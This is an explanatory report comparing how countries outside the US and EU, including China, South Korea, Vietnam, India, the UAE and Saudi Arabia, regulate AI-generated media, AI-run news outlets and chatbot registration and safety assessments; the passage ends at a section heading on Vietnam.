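# How countries outside the US and EU regulate AI-generated media and chatbots

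## What is being regulated, and the legal tools governments use

Governments across Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America have begun to regulate AI-generated articles, voice imitations and video, as well as chatbots that talk with the public. Most have built on existing rules. China extended its internet regulations, India amended its rules for online platforms, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) applies a media law. South Korea and Vietnam each passed a general AI law. Saudi Arabia has issued a lot of guidance on AI but has not passed an AI law.

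Much of the binding law is less than a year old. Between 22 January and 15 July 2026, new rules took effect in South Korea, India, Vietnam, Brazil and China, in that order. Lawmakers in these countries use different words for similar things and occasionally give the same word different meanings, so this section starts by defining the basic terms.

### Media and chatbots

AI-generated media means text, images, audio or video that an AI system has made or substantially altered. China's labelling rules use a similar definition that also covers virtual scenes, as shown in AGORA's English text of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). One Chinese example is an AI-generated rumour, spread in March 2025, that a top male celebrity had gambled and lost in Macau, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*.

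The word "altered" could make the definition too broad, since phone cameras routinely use AI to sharpen ordinary photographs. Vietnam's lawmakers narrowed it. In the official English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the duty to notify the public applies to AI-edited content only if it could confuse people about whether the events or persons are real.

An AI-operated outlet is a news site, channel, station or account whose content AI mostly chooses, writes or presents. In August 2024 a group of Venezuelan journalists launched Operación Retuit, a video news programme with two AI avatars as presenters, so that its reporters could stay off camera during a wave of arrests. The programme meets the definition because AI presented it, even though humans did the reporting. A newspaper that occasionally runs an AI illustration does not meet the definition, although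 the illustration is AI-generated media. China has drafted separate rules for "digital humans", which *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) describes as virtual figures that simulate human appearance. The draft covers virtual presenters, AI actors and virtual idols.

A consumer chatbot is a conversational AI service that a company offers to the general public. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, is a general-purpose consumer chatbot, meaning that people use it for any task. A companion chatbot imitates a personality and offers continuing emotional interaction. ByteDance's Maoxiang app is an example.

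China's rules on companion chatbots apply to services that simulate a person's traits, ways of thinking and style of communication in order to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by 解, 任 and 周, three lawyers at the Beijing firm Han Kun, lists virtual partners and AI counselling as typical cases. Customer-service bots, work assistants and study aids are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A work assistant can therefore also count as a companion, but the text sets no threshold for how much comforting makes it one.

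Two of the largest companies, ByteDance and Alibaba, removed that ambiguity from their own products by discontinuing the companion features in their general-purpose chatbots, Doubao and Qianwen, on 15 July 2026, the day the rules took effect. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reported that Doubao's users had three months to move their data to Maoxiang before ByteDance deleted it.

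### One video, from the model to a phone

Suppose an employee at a travel agency in Hanoi uses a video generator to make a thirty-second advertisement showing a famous singer walking through Hoi An, though the singer was never there. The employee posts the clip to a short-video app, where a viewer sees it.

The company that offers the video generator is the provider. Vietnam's law defines a provider as whoever puts an AI system into use under its own name or brand, even if another firm built it. The firm that built or trained the model is the developer. The travel agency is the deployer because it uses the system for business. Someone who makes the same clip at home for fun is not a deployer, since the definition excludes personal, non-commercial use. The short-video app is the platform, which hosts and distributes what others post. The singer is an "affected person" under the statute, meaning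 someone whose rights or reputation the output affects.

Each of the three businesses can do something the others cannot. Only the provider can reliably mark the file when it is created. The agency knows that the singer is fake and why it wanted a singer. The platform reaches the viewer and can take the clip down.

Chinese regulators divide responsibility for AI-generated media among several parties. The provider of the AI service must embed a machine-readable mark in a clip, the person posting it must declare it as AI-generated, and the platform must check the file and show viewers a notice. Before listing an app, app stores must ask whether it offers generative AI. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that companies including the model developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu have introduced labelling measures.

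South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates "AI business operators", and the law firm Shin & Kim explains that using AI output in one's own content does not make a person an operator. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is only a user and has no obligations under the act. By the same reasoning, the travel agency would also be a user if it were in Seoul. The government has taken this position publicly, as the headline of Asia Business Daily's *Users Utilizing AI-Generated Images and Videos Are Not Subject to Regulation* indicates. The agency would therefore have to label the same advertisement in Vietnam and declare it in China, but would have no obligations under the Korean act.

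The Korean act's terms can mislead readers who compare laws in English. The act divides operators into those that develop AI and those that build products or services on AI from a developer. A translation from the Taiwanese university NYCU uses "AI deployer" for the second group, but Cooley, an American law firm, warns that neither Korean category corresponds to "provider" or "deployer" in European law. Shin & Kim's example of an operator is Wrtn Technologies, which sells a writing service that runs on AI models. In Vietnam, a similar company would be a provider.

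India's rules bind platforms and other "intermediaries", a category that Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* defines as anyone who receives, stores or sends material on another person's behalf. According to the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, the duties also cover intermediaries that offer tools to create synthetic content (*IT (Amendment) Rules, 2026*, 2026). A company that runs a video generator could therefore fall into the same legal category as the app that hosts the video.

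AI services are often run from abroad, and the laws differ on whether they cover foreign providers. South Korea's act covers foreign systems that affect users in the country, and Vietnam's covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities there. China's general rules on generative AI expressly cover foreign providers. Its companion chatbot rules do not specify whether they do, and the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks they are unlikely to cover services run from abroad.

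### The tools, in the order they act

Governments can intervene before publication or release by requiring a media outlet to hold a licence or a provider to have its chatbot checked. In China, a company launching a companion chatbot must carry out a safety assessment of its own service and submit the report to the provincial internet regulator. Vietnam leaves more to the provider, who assigns the system one of three risk levels and notifies the Ministry of Science and Technology if the level is medium or high. The medium level is the most relevant to chatbots and synthetic media because it covers systems that could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI.

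Once a service is running, disclosure rules require the provider or deployer to tell people that a video is synthetic or that they are talking to a machine. A visible label is a mark or announcement that people can see or hear, and an embedded label is data inside the file for software to read. Chatbot rules add protections such as reminders after long sessions and restrictions for children.

Platforms remove content after a complaint or an official order. India gives them three hours to take down unlawful content after a valid notice (Hogan Lovells, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*). The pressure to meet such deadlines comes largely from safe harbour, a platform's legal protection from liability for what its users post. This protection depends on meeting set conditions, and a platform that misses a deadline can lose it for the post in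 question. Regulators can also act against the AI service itself. In Vietnam, they may order a provider to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident.

The last stage is compensation and punishment after someone has suffered harm, which includes fines, closure orders and criminal charges. Vietnam's rule for high-risk systems is unusually favourable to victims. Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the deployer must compensate the injured person even if it followed every regulation, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

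Tools that apply before any harm occurs cover every provider, including the many whose products would never have hurt anyone, while those that apply afterwards leave harmless services alone but work only if there is a victim who can find out whom to sue. Disclosure can help identify the provider. China's embedded labels must contain the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted by Geopolitechs, says one purpose of the system is to allow content to be traced later, so the labels may help investigators months afterwards even if viewers ignore them.

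### Which laws supply the tools

South Korea and Vietnam have each put most of their AI-specific legal duties into a single statute. The European Union did this earlier with its AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, and Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that many concepts in Vietnam's law come from the EU act. The United States has no comparable federal statute and relies on state laws, lawsuits under general law and voluntary commitments from companies.

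Internet regulation is the other main source of rules. Chinese government departments issued the country's labelling and chatbot regulations under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. India's ministry likewise used a power that parliament had given it in section 87 of the Information Technology Act 2000, according to Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*. This route is quick. The Indian ministry published a draft in October 2025 and had binding rules in force by 20 February 2026, without a new act of parliament. However, such rules cannot go further than the parent law allows.

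Media law covers licences, editorial responsibility and forbidden content, and it can apply to an AI presenter without mentioning AI. 解 and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to news publishing or film production, so an AI-operated news outlet must follow the media rules for those activities. Child protection law works in a similar way. Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent applies to online products and services that minors are likely to use, whether or not they contain AI.

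Health law applies when a chatbot starts to resemble a therapist or a medical device. China's companion rules require services that touch on health to also satisfy the health authorities. South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (translated by Georgetown University, CSET, 2025) lists health care services and medical devices among its "high-impact" uses.

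General civil law also applies, and it has long allowed claims for defamation, breach of contract and injury. The singer in the travel advertisement would have had a case in Vietnam before the AI law existed, because the country's Civil Code gives individuals a right over the use of their own image.

Several of these legal sources can apply to the same product. Latham & Watkins stresses that China's companion rules supplement the earlier ones, so a single app may need an algorithm filing under a 2022 regulation, labels under the 2023 and 2025 rules, and a safety assessment under the 2026 rules.

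### Binding rules, drafts and guidance

A binding rule creates a duty that an authority or a court can enforce. A draft creates no such duty, and guidance is official advice with no penalty of its own. News coverage can obscure these differences by saying that a government "introduces" the same rule at several stages. China's companion chatbot rules first appeared as a draft on 27 December 2025. The government adopted the final version on 10 April 2026, and companies had to comply from 15 July, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*. A news article from January 2026 could therefore refer to "China's companion chatbot rules" when they were still a draft that no one had to obey.

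Guidance that interprets a binding law deserves more weight than guidance with no law behind it. South Korea's science ministry has published guidelines on the AI Basic Act. Eichen calls them "interpretive rather than legally binding" in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A company can disregard them, but that would be unwise because the act still applies and the ministry that wrote them also enforces it.

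Most of Saudi Arabia's AI guidance is not backed by a statute. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) has issued generative AI guidelines for the public and for government bodies, a set of ethics principles, and a detailed document on deepfakes that covers consent and watermarking. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, the country has no AI-specific law, and these documents are not binding unless they connect to a law that is. The only Saudi draft law with "AI" in its title, the Global AI Hub Law of April 2025, concerns foreign data stored in the kingdom and would not regulate AI systems.

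A Saudi advertiser who leaves the recommended watermark off a synthetic video breaks no AI rule. If making the video involved misusing a real person's data, the Personal Data Protection Law, which SDAIA also enforces, could apply. Governments rely on guidance because it is easy to write and revise, whereas a legal duty needs a legal basis, an authority with powers to enforce it and a consequence for disobedience. A government may also prefer guidance while it is trying to attract AI companies.

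The table gives the position of the main instruments on 6 December 2026.

| Country and instrument | Type | Date in force | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, deep synthesis provisions | Binding regulation | 10 January 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other departments |
| China, generative AI measures | Binding regulation | 15 August 2023 | CAC and other departments |
| China, labelling measures | Binding regulation | 1 September 2025 | CAC and other departments |
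| China, companion chatbot measures | Binding regulation | 15 July 2026 | CAC and other departments |
| China, digital human measures | Draft | None; consultation closed 6 May 2026 | CAC |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Statute | 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Statute | 1 March 2026 | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| India, IT Rules amendment | Binding rules under a statute | 20 February 2026 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
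| UAE, media regulation law | Federal decree-law | Late 2023 | National Media Authority |
| Saudi Arabia, generative AI and deepfake guidelines | Guidance | None | SDAIA |
| Brazil, Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent | Statute | 17 March 2026 | National Data Protection Agency |

Two of these laws take full effect only some time after their start dates. The US International Trade Administration reports that South Korea's ministry is generally holding back investigations and fines for at least the first year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. In Vietnam, systems that were already running on 1 March 2026 have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in health care, education and finance. A Vietnamese health chatbot that launched in February 2026 therefore has until September 2027 to comply, unless the authorities decide it poses a serious risk and suspend it sooner.

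## Media licences and outlets run by AI

A media licence is official permission to publish or broadcast to the public. The state grants it before an outlet launches, attaches conditions, and can later withdraw it. Licensing laws determine who can run an AI-operated outlet, because they require an identifiable person or company to be responsible for the content.

The UAE has a recent, broad media law, which its regulator has already applied to AI-generated images.

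### Who needs a licence in the UAE

The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law No. (55) of 2023 Concerning Media Regulation* took effect on 1 December 2023 and replaced a 1980 press law. It applies to anyone who carries out "media activities" in the country, paid or unpaid. These include television, video on demand, newspapers, films, video games and digital media, but not private correspondence. The decree doesn't mention AI, but its definition of a media outlet includes "any modern or future technology that may be integrated into the media sector", which is broad enough to cover a channel with a synthetic presenter.

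A licence is for a media institution, meaning a company or other legal person that does only media work. A permit allows an individual or another kind of organisation to carry out one specific activity for a set period.

Both individuals and companies can own a media outlet. An individual needs full legal capacity, a good reputation and no conviction for a crime of dishonesty, unless the courts have rehabilitated them. A company must limit its business to media. A firm that sells language models to banks would therefore have to set up a separate company to hold the licence for a news channel.

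The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (68) of 2024* (2024), the decree's executive regulation, sets out the application rules. Applicants for a licence submit identity documents, the company's founding documents and a letter appointing a director general. The authority has three working days to decide on a complete application, unless another government body must also approve it. The licence lasts one year, and its holder loses it automatically after failing to apply for renewal within ninety days of its expiry. The holder cannot rent it out or bring in a new partner without approval. For permits, the authority has fifteen working days to reply, after which an unanswered application counts as rejected.

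Under the decree, the licensing authority is the local government body responsible for media or, in emirates without one, the federal regulator. That regulator was the UAE Media Council until December 2025, when the government replaced it with the National Media Authority. The National (2025) reported that the new authority would license all media outlets, including digital ones, and take over the functions of the state news agency, WAM. The official portal UAE Legislation lists producing news services among the authority's tasks, so the regulator is also a news publisher.

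Free zones are areas with their own business rules, which the emirates created partly to attract foreign companies. Media companies there also need a licence, which covers only work done inside the zone, and they must follow the same content standards as everyone else. According to Reed Smith's *Expanded Regulatory Framework for the UAE Media Sector*, free-zone companies pay fees under a separate schedule from 2016, but the penalties that the Cabinet set in 2025 apply to them as well. In August 2025, the Dubai Development Authority reminded media companies in *Circular 630* to comply with the federal law. A foreign start-up that chooses a free zone for its AI news service may therefore pay different fees, but it gains no extra editorial freedom.

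In 2025 the Media Council also announced it was developing a separate policy for licensing digital news platforms. Neither the council nor its successor appears to have issued the policy by 6 December 2026. Until one of them does, an AI-operated news site falls under the general rules for digital media and newspapers.

### Permits for individuals

The decree also requires individuals to obtain a permit to provide "advertising or media content" on social media, even if nobody pays them. The regulator applies this rule mainly through the advertiser permit, which became mandatory on 31 January 2026. The permit covers anyone who posts promotional material, including people paid only in free products, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE influencer licence deadline looms*. Applicants must be at least 18, hold a trade or freelance licence that allows media or advertising work, and have a police-cleared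 certificate of good conduct. Citizens and residents who registered before the deadline pay nothing for three years and AED 1,000 (about $270) a year after that. Visiting influencers apply through a licensed local agency and pay AED 500 for three months.

The UAE had 15,000 licensed content creators by June 2026, according to the authority's vice-chairman, quoted in Al Bayan's *15 ألف صانع محتوى مرخص في الإمارات* (2026).

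These conditions also make the person who runs a virtual influencer's account responsible for it. An AI-generated character has no age or police record, so that person must apply for the permit, which identifies them to the regulator even though followers may not know who they are. They must display the permit number on the profile and can advertise only through accounts linked to the permit.

It is less clear whether someone who posts AI-generated news commentary without advertising needs a permit. The decree's phrase "media content" seems to cover such commentary, and the UAE's *Cabinet Resolution of 2025 Regarding the Administrative Violations and Penalties* (2025) uses the same phrase to set a fine for people who keep posting after their permit expires. However, Pinsent Masons describes the permit scheme as covering only promotional content.

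Oman's information ministry is more explicit about news accounts. In June 2026, it reminded influencers, operators of news accounts and managers of online channels that they all need a media licence (Subash, 2026, *MoI Calls for Mandatory Licensing of Digital Media Activities*).

### AI images of national symbols and public figures

On 25 September 2025 the UAE Media Council announced that using AI to depict national symbols or public figures without prior official approval violates the country's media content standards. The newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2025) reported that the council addressed the warning to all social media users as well as media companies. The National Media Authority repeated the warning in a post on X on 29 September 2026. *UAE warns against AI-generated images of national symbols, public figures without approval* (Ata, 2026) reports that the authority based it on existing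 rules that require respect for the system of government, national symbols and national identity, and prohibit false or misleading material.

Those rules are in article 17 of the decree, which forbids disrespect and false news but does not require anyone to seek approval before depicting a public figure. The executive regulation doesn't require this either, although it does require approval of film and play scripts in general. The approval rule therefore appears to be the regulator's own interpretation of the content standards, and it goes further than their wording. Under this rule, even a respectful AI portrait of a minister, clearly labelled as synthetic, would be a violation if its maker had not sought approval first.

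The rules clearly restrict satire. A cartoonist who draws a minister by hand has to consider the "respect" standards, but one who generates the same caricature with AI also needs permission from the state, which may be the target of the joke. According to the newspaper reports, neither announcement makes an exception for satire or defines a "public figure". The term could cover only the country's rulers and ministers, or also footballers and business executives.

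A broadcaster might want to show a few seconds of a circulating deepfake of a central bank governor to explain why it is fake. The 2026 warning concerns people who "generate" such images, and the broadcaster would not have generated this one. Using AI to dub a minister's real speech into Hindi is harder to classify because the voice would be synthetic but the words would be a translation of what the minister said, so a cautious editor would probably use subtitles instead.

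### Saudi Arabia's AI Principles in Media

Saudi Arabia has separate guidance for AI in the media. The media ministry and the data authority SDAIA launched AI Principles in Media at the fifth Saudi Media Forum in early 2026, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Saudi Media Ministry and SDAIA Launch Key Initiatives at Saudi Media Forum*. The consultancy DGA Group analysed the formally issued version in May.

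DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s Emerging Approach to AI Governance in Media* (2026) lists the eight principles as follows:

1. Transparency and disclosure of AI-generated content
2. Credibility and integrity of information
3. Protection of privacy, particularly for children and public figures
4. A ban on misleading or harmful content, such as deepfakes
5. Accountability at every stage, from production to redistribution
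6. Fairness and non-discrimination
7. Public awareness and media literacy
8. Impact assessments before using AI in sensitive areas such as news and politics

Other published lists of the principles differ. Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Reinforces Its Global Leadership in Responsible Media* has much the same first six principles but ends with technical security and intellectual property. Okaz's *8 مبادئ للاستخدام الآمن والنزيه للذكاء الاصطناعي في الإعلام* (2026), from November, includes responsible innovation and reliable data. The most important difference for a newsroom is the impact assessment, which DGA Group and Okaz include but Al Riyadh Daily does not.

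The principles cover almost everyone who publishes: traditional media, social media platforms, influencers, journalists, individual creators, and foreign platforms that serve Saudi audiences. They apply to content made partly or entirely by AI.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE treat the imitation of real people differently. Okaz reports that the Saudi principles forbid imitating a person's identity without explicit permission, and it lists this under the protection of personal data and digital rights. Presumably, the permission has to come from the person being imitated. A Saudi comedian who wants to clone a singer's voice should therefore ask the singer, whereas in the UAE an official has to approve the use if the singer counts as a public figure.

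The consultancy DGA Group writes that the document is neither a binding law nor a policy approved by the Council of Ministers and creates no new legal obligations, but that it may influence how authorities interpret and enforce existing laws. Suppose a news site publishes an AI-written story that falsely accuses a shopkeeper of fraud. The shopkeeper's complaint would rest on existing law. But because the principles advise checking such stories, a regulator could cite the site's failure to do so as evidence of carelessness.

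Saudi officials and lawyers increasingly talk about the principles as if they were rules. On 3 November 2026 the General Authority of Media Regulation told AI users to comply with them. In June the lawyer Faisal Al-Osaimi told Okaz that the authority's controls on AI content require media organisations to review material before publication and make the publisher fully responsible even for content that AI created. But when he discussed penalties, he cited older laws, chiefly the Anti-Cyber Crime Law and the Personal Data Protection Law. This fits DGA Group's reading. A publisher that ignores the principles faces little risk of penalties unless its content also breaks one of those laws.

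SDAIA's guidelines on deepfakes have a similar status. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Fresh Guidelines to Regulate Deepfakes* describes an updated version that presents deepfakes as useful in areas such as film, education and health care, for instance to rebuild the voice of a patient with ALS, a disease that can take away speech. Under the guidelines, creators should obtain explicit consent, keep auditable records of it, and add watermarks that are hard to remove, and developers should let people have their likeness removed from training data. The guidelines also advise regulators to set up a formal approval process for commercial deepfakes, which could one day affect synthetic presenters.

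Arab News' *SDAIA issues deepfakes guidelines to regulate responsible AI use* reports that the guidelines "mandate" compliance with data privacy laws, but developers already had to comply with the Personal Data Protection Law before SDAIA wrote the guidelines.

Oman took a comparable step on 1 December 2026. In a statement, its information ministry asked people to disclose AI-generated material, have a human review it before publication and respect national symbols (reproduced in Times of Oman, *Information Ministry calls for responsible use of AI in content production, circulation*, 2026). It also asked them not to present inaccurate AI images of Omani dress, architecture or customs as real. The ministry told users to obtain any approvals that existing regulations require when they imitate someone's face or voice, but it did not demand official approval for every AI image of a public figure.

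### Rules for AI presenters

News outlets have used AI presenters since at least 2018, when China's state news agency, Xinhua, introduced one modelled on a real newsreader, Qiu Hao. In 2023 the website Kuwait News introduced Fedha, an AI presenter with an invented face.

The term "AI newsroom" is less precise. The UAE company 19NINETY has launched what it calls the country's first AI-powered newsroom, according to MEA Tech Watch's *19NINETY Unveils UAE's First AI-Powered Newsroom to Accelerate Digital Media Innovation*. The article describes AI in newsroom operations, publishing and audience engagement but does not claim that AI chooses or writes most of the news, so 19NINETY may be a newsroom that uses many AI tools rather than an outlet run by AI.

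China has drafted the most detailed rules for synthetic presenters. Its draft measures on digital humans divide responsibility among the technology supplier, the service provider, the user of the digital human and the platform that distributes it. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, point out that the user would have the same duties as the provider to disclose the presenter's identity, check content and respond to emergencies. A television station that rents a presenter from a technology company would be a user, so it could not leave those tasks to the supplier.

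A label containing the words "digital human" would have to stay on screen the whole time. Anyone who builds a digital human from a real person's sensitive data, such as their face, would need that person's separate consent and would have to retire the character if the person withdrew it. Under these rules, Qiu Hao could have made Xinhua retire its 2018 presenter by withdrawing his consent. An invented face like Fedha's would not require such consent unless its makers had used a real person's data.

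Some developers in China may also have to pass an ethics review under measures that ten government departments issued on 2 April 2026. The measures require outside experts to review the development of AI systems that can mobilise public opinion. 段 and colleagues think virtual presenters used on a large scale could fall into this category.

Australia's 2026 commercial radio code requires stations to disclose when a synthetic voice hosts a regular programme or news broadcast (ACMA, *New commercial radio code now in effect*).

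### A channel with no human editor

Suppose a company runs a 24-hour online video channel. Software selects stories from news agency feeds, writes the scripts and generates the presenter. The only staff are two engineers and a sales manager. One night the system confuses two officials with similar names, and the presenter wrongly announces that a minister has resigned.

In the UAE, a company could hold the licence for a news channel run by AI if it did only media work and appointed a director general. The AI software itself could not hold the licence, because only a natural or legal person can own a media outlet. For a broadcasting licence, the company would have to submit its programme plans and details of its employees and their experience. The executive regulation does not list an editor-in-chief among the conditions for broadcasting, so the channel could in principle qualify without one.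 However, the licensing authority can add conditions, and it might well do so for a news channel with no journalists.

If the company also posts its scripts as articles on a news site, the site counts as a newspaper, which the decree defines as any paper or digital publication with a fixed title and informational content. Every newspaper needs an editor-in-chief with an academic qualification and at least a year's experience, and the editor's name must appear on the site. But the regulation does not require the editor to read anything before publication, so the company could hire one qualified person as editor and publish thousands of articles that nobody had checked.

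The announcement about the minister would breach the UAE's standard against false news, which does not distinguish between lies and honest mistakes. The decree makes "the party responsible" for a digital media activity liable for what it publishes, whether or not it has a permit. It does not specify whether that party is the owner, the director general or the editor. Regulators can sanction both a company and the people in charge of it, so the director general could be punished for a sentence that no human wrote or read. The decree does not mention the provider of the language model. The channel would also have needed official approval to show an AI-generated picture of the minister during the bulletin.

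Saudi Arabia licenses broadcasters under its Audiovisual Media Law, which predates the AI principles, and the principles do not create a special licence for AI-operated channels. Under the principles, an outlet should carry out an impact assessment before it uses AI for news, and the controls that Al-Osaimi describes include review before publication. A channel with no editor is hard to reconcile with either. The company would be responsible for the false report as its publisher. It is unclear whether the review has to involve a person. Al-Osaimi refers to "clear mechanisms" for checking content, and the company could argue that a second AI system that checks the first is one.

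In China the application would probably fail at once. The *Provisions on the Administration of Internet News Information Services*, in force since 2017, require a licence for news websites, apps and public accounts. The holder must be a legal entity established in China, with full-time editing and review staff and an editor-in-chief who is a Chinese citizen. The editor-in-chief has overall responsibility for the content and so would answer for the report about the minister. Only news organisations, companies they control and bodies under the state's propaganda departments can publish original reporting, and foreign investors cannot set up such services.

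A private Chinese company could hire an editor and apply to republish news from approved sources. Republishers must not distort the original story, but the 2017 provisions came before today's language models and do not address software that rewrites every story. A regulator could treat the rewritten stories as republished news or as original reporting, which the company has no right to produce.

### Accountability and press freedom

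The best argument for licensing is that it makes someone answerable for an AI-run channel. An AI system cannot pay compensation, publish a sincere apology or lose its job. Software also makes it cheap to run a news site, so one person can operate dozens under different names. If the channel is licensed, a minister it misreports can complain to a company and its director general. UAE broadcasters must also keep a record of everything they air for twelve months, which would help an investigator find out what a presenter said even after the channel had deleted the clip.

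That argument supports making publishers identify themselves, but it does not by itself justify letting officials decide who may publish or requiring outlets to respect government policy. The UAE's content standards require outlets to respect the state's domestic and foreign policy and to avoid anything that might harm its foreign relations. An accurate report about a failed trade negotiation could breach them. Licences last only a year, so an editor who publishes such a report has to think about the next renewal. The regulator also publishes news and officially aims to "unify the UAE's media line", which makes it harder to trust it to treat a critical outlet fairly.

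The UN Human Rights Committee drew a similar distinction in its General Comment No. 34 (2011). It found general state licensing of journalists incompatible with freedom of expression, but it accepted broadcasting licences and recommended that an independent authority grant them. The comment interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UAE and Saudi Arabia have not joined and China has signed but not ratified, so it does not bind any of the three. It still helps to distinguish between the parts of their systems that protect the public and the parts that protect the government. A rule that every news outlet must publish the name of a responsible person would deal with the channel that has no editor, without needing a standard about foreign policy.

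Even a rule that only requires outlets to name a responsible person would endanger some journalists. The Venezuelan reporters behind Operación Retuit used AI presenters because showing their own faces could have led to their arrest. A licensing system like the UAE's would have required an identity card with the application, and a naming rule alone would still have exposed one of them. Regulators could reduce the risk by letting an independent body hold the name and release it only on a court's order, but this would help only where journalists can trust the courts.

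## Registration and safety checks before a chatbot is launched

Rules for launching a chatbot concern how the product works and what it might do to its users, whereas media licences control who may publish. China requires the provider of a public chatbot to send documents to the internet regulator and obtain a registration number. Vietnam asks providers to classify their own systems by risk, and South Korea asks them to check whether a system is "high-impact".

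### China's general procedure

The oldest step is the algorithm filing, which dates from China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. Those rules also cover algorithms that generate content. 解 and colleagues explain that the duty to file applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capacity", meaning roughly that they can spread opinions or move people to act. In practice, this includes chatbots open to the public. The provider submits its name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and a self-assessment report through an online system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The filing is due within ten working days after the service starts, so this step alone would not delay a launch. The 2023 deep synthesis provisions extended the duty to companies that supply the technology, so the firm behind a chatbot's model may also have to file.

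The 2023 generative AI measures added a security assessment for the same services, which the provider can do itself or hire an outside firm to do. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets out the tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the provider draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the chatbot's answers must be acceptable. The provider also checks samples of the training data and tests whether the chatbot refuses the questions it should refuse.

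The provider then applies for registration through the internet office of its province or city. The file normally contains an application form, the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules given to the people who labelled the training data, a list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The local office examines it, and the CAC completes the registration. Chinese law calls this a "filing", but it works much like an approval because a provider cannot get a registration number until officials accept the file.

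A company that builds its chatbot on somebody else's registered model follows an easier procedure. It records the app with the local internet office instead of registering it nationally with the CAC. English-language sources often call the national procedure "filing" and the local one "registration", which can make the official figures confusing.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national registration and local offices had recorded 955 apps or functions, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, 国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC registered 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 it registered in all of 2025. National registrations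 also rose during 2026, from 48 in January and February to 133 in September and October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

Beijing's office had registered 325 services by 28 October, about a quarter of all registered services, according to 京报网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Applicants can phone the office on working days.

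After launch, the app must show the registered model's name and number in a prominent place or on its product page, so users can find out which model is behind the chatbot. A company that never offers its system to the public can skip registration, because the 2023 measures, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, exclude internal research and use.

### The extra assessment for companion chatbots

The safety assessment for companion chatbots, required since 15 July 2026, comes on top of these steps. City-Yuwa's translation of the rules lists the events that trigger it:

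1. The provider launches a companion service or adds companion features to an existing product.
2. New technology changes the service in a major way.
3. The service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
4. The service may pose a risk to national security or the public interest.
5. Another situation arises that the CAC or other departments have specified.

A provincial or national office can also order an assessment at any time.

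The report must cover the provider's safety measures, its training data, and how it recognises and responds to users in extreme distress. It must also describe the number of users, how long they spend on the service and how old they are, as well as protections for children and elderly people, the handling of complaints, and the repair of any serious problems already found. (The protections themselves are the subject of a later section.)

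Before launch, an app has no user complaints or records of late-night use, so its first report can describe only plans and forecasts. The assessment at 100,000 monthly users may therefore be the first with real evidence about dependence. The wording also seems to leave a gap for small apps that were already running on 15 July. If such an app adds no features and stays below both thresholds, it may not need an assessment until an official asks for one.

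The rules require the provider to submit the report but do not explicitly require it to wait for the provincial office's approval. Each year the office reviews the reports on paper and checks the facts. If a provider has not done the assessment properly, the office must order it to redo the work by a deadline and may inspect its premises. The CAC's offices also check algorithm filings every year.

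As a second check, app stores must verify a companion app's safety assessment and filings before listing it. If anything is missing, they can refuse the app, attach a warning, suspend the service or remove it. This gives small providers a strong reason to finish their paperwork, since an app missing from the main stores will struggle to find users. However, the duty falls on stores and other app distributors, so a companion that runs only on its own website may never go through this check.

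The ethics review that may apply to virtual presenters can also apply to companion chatbots. Latham & Watkins note that it covers certain high-risk AI work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

Characters made by users are particularly hard to assess in advance, because a provider can test those its own staff designed but users can quickly create thousands more. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen (also written Qianwen) had let users turn the general chatbot into a tutor, role-playing character or companion with a fixed persona. The difficulty of testing these characters may be one reason their providers withdrew the feature when the rules took effect. According to *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (崔, 2026), Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a Chinese state institute for the electronics industry, expects platforms to review custom characters before publication.

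### Vietnam's three risk tiers

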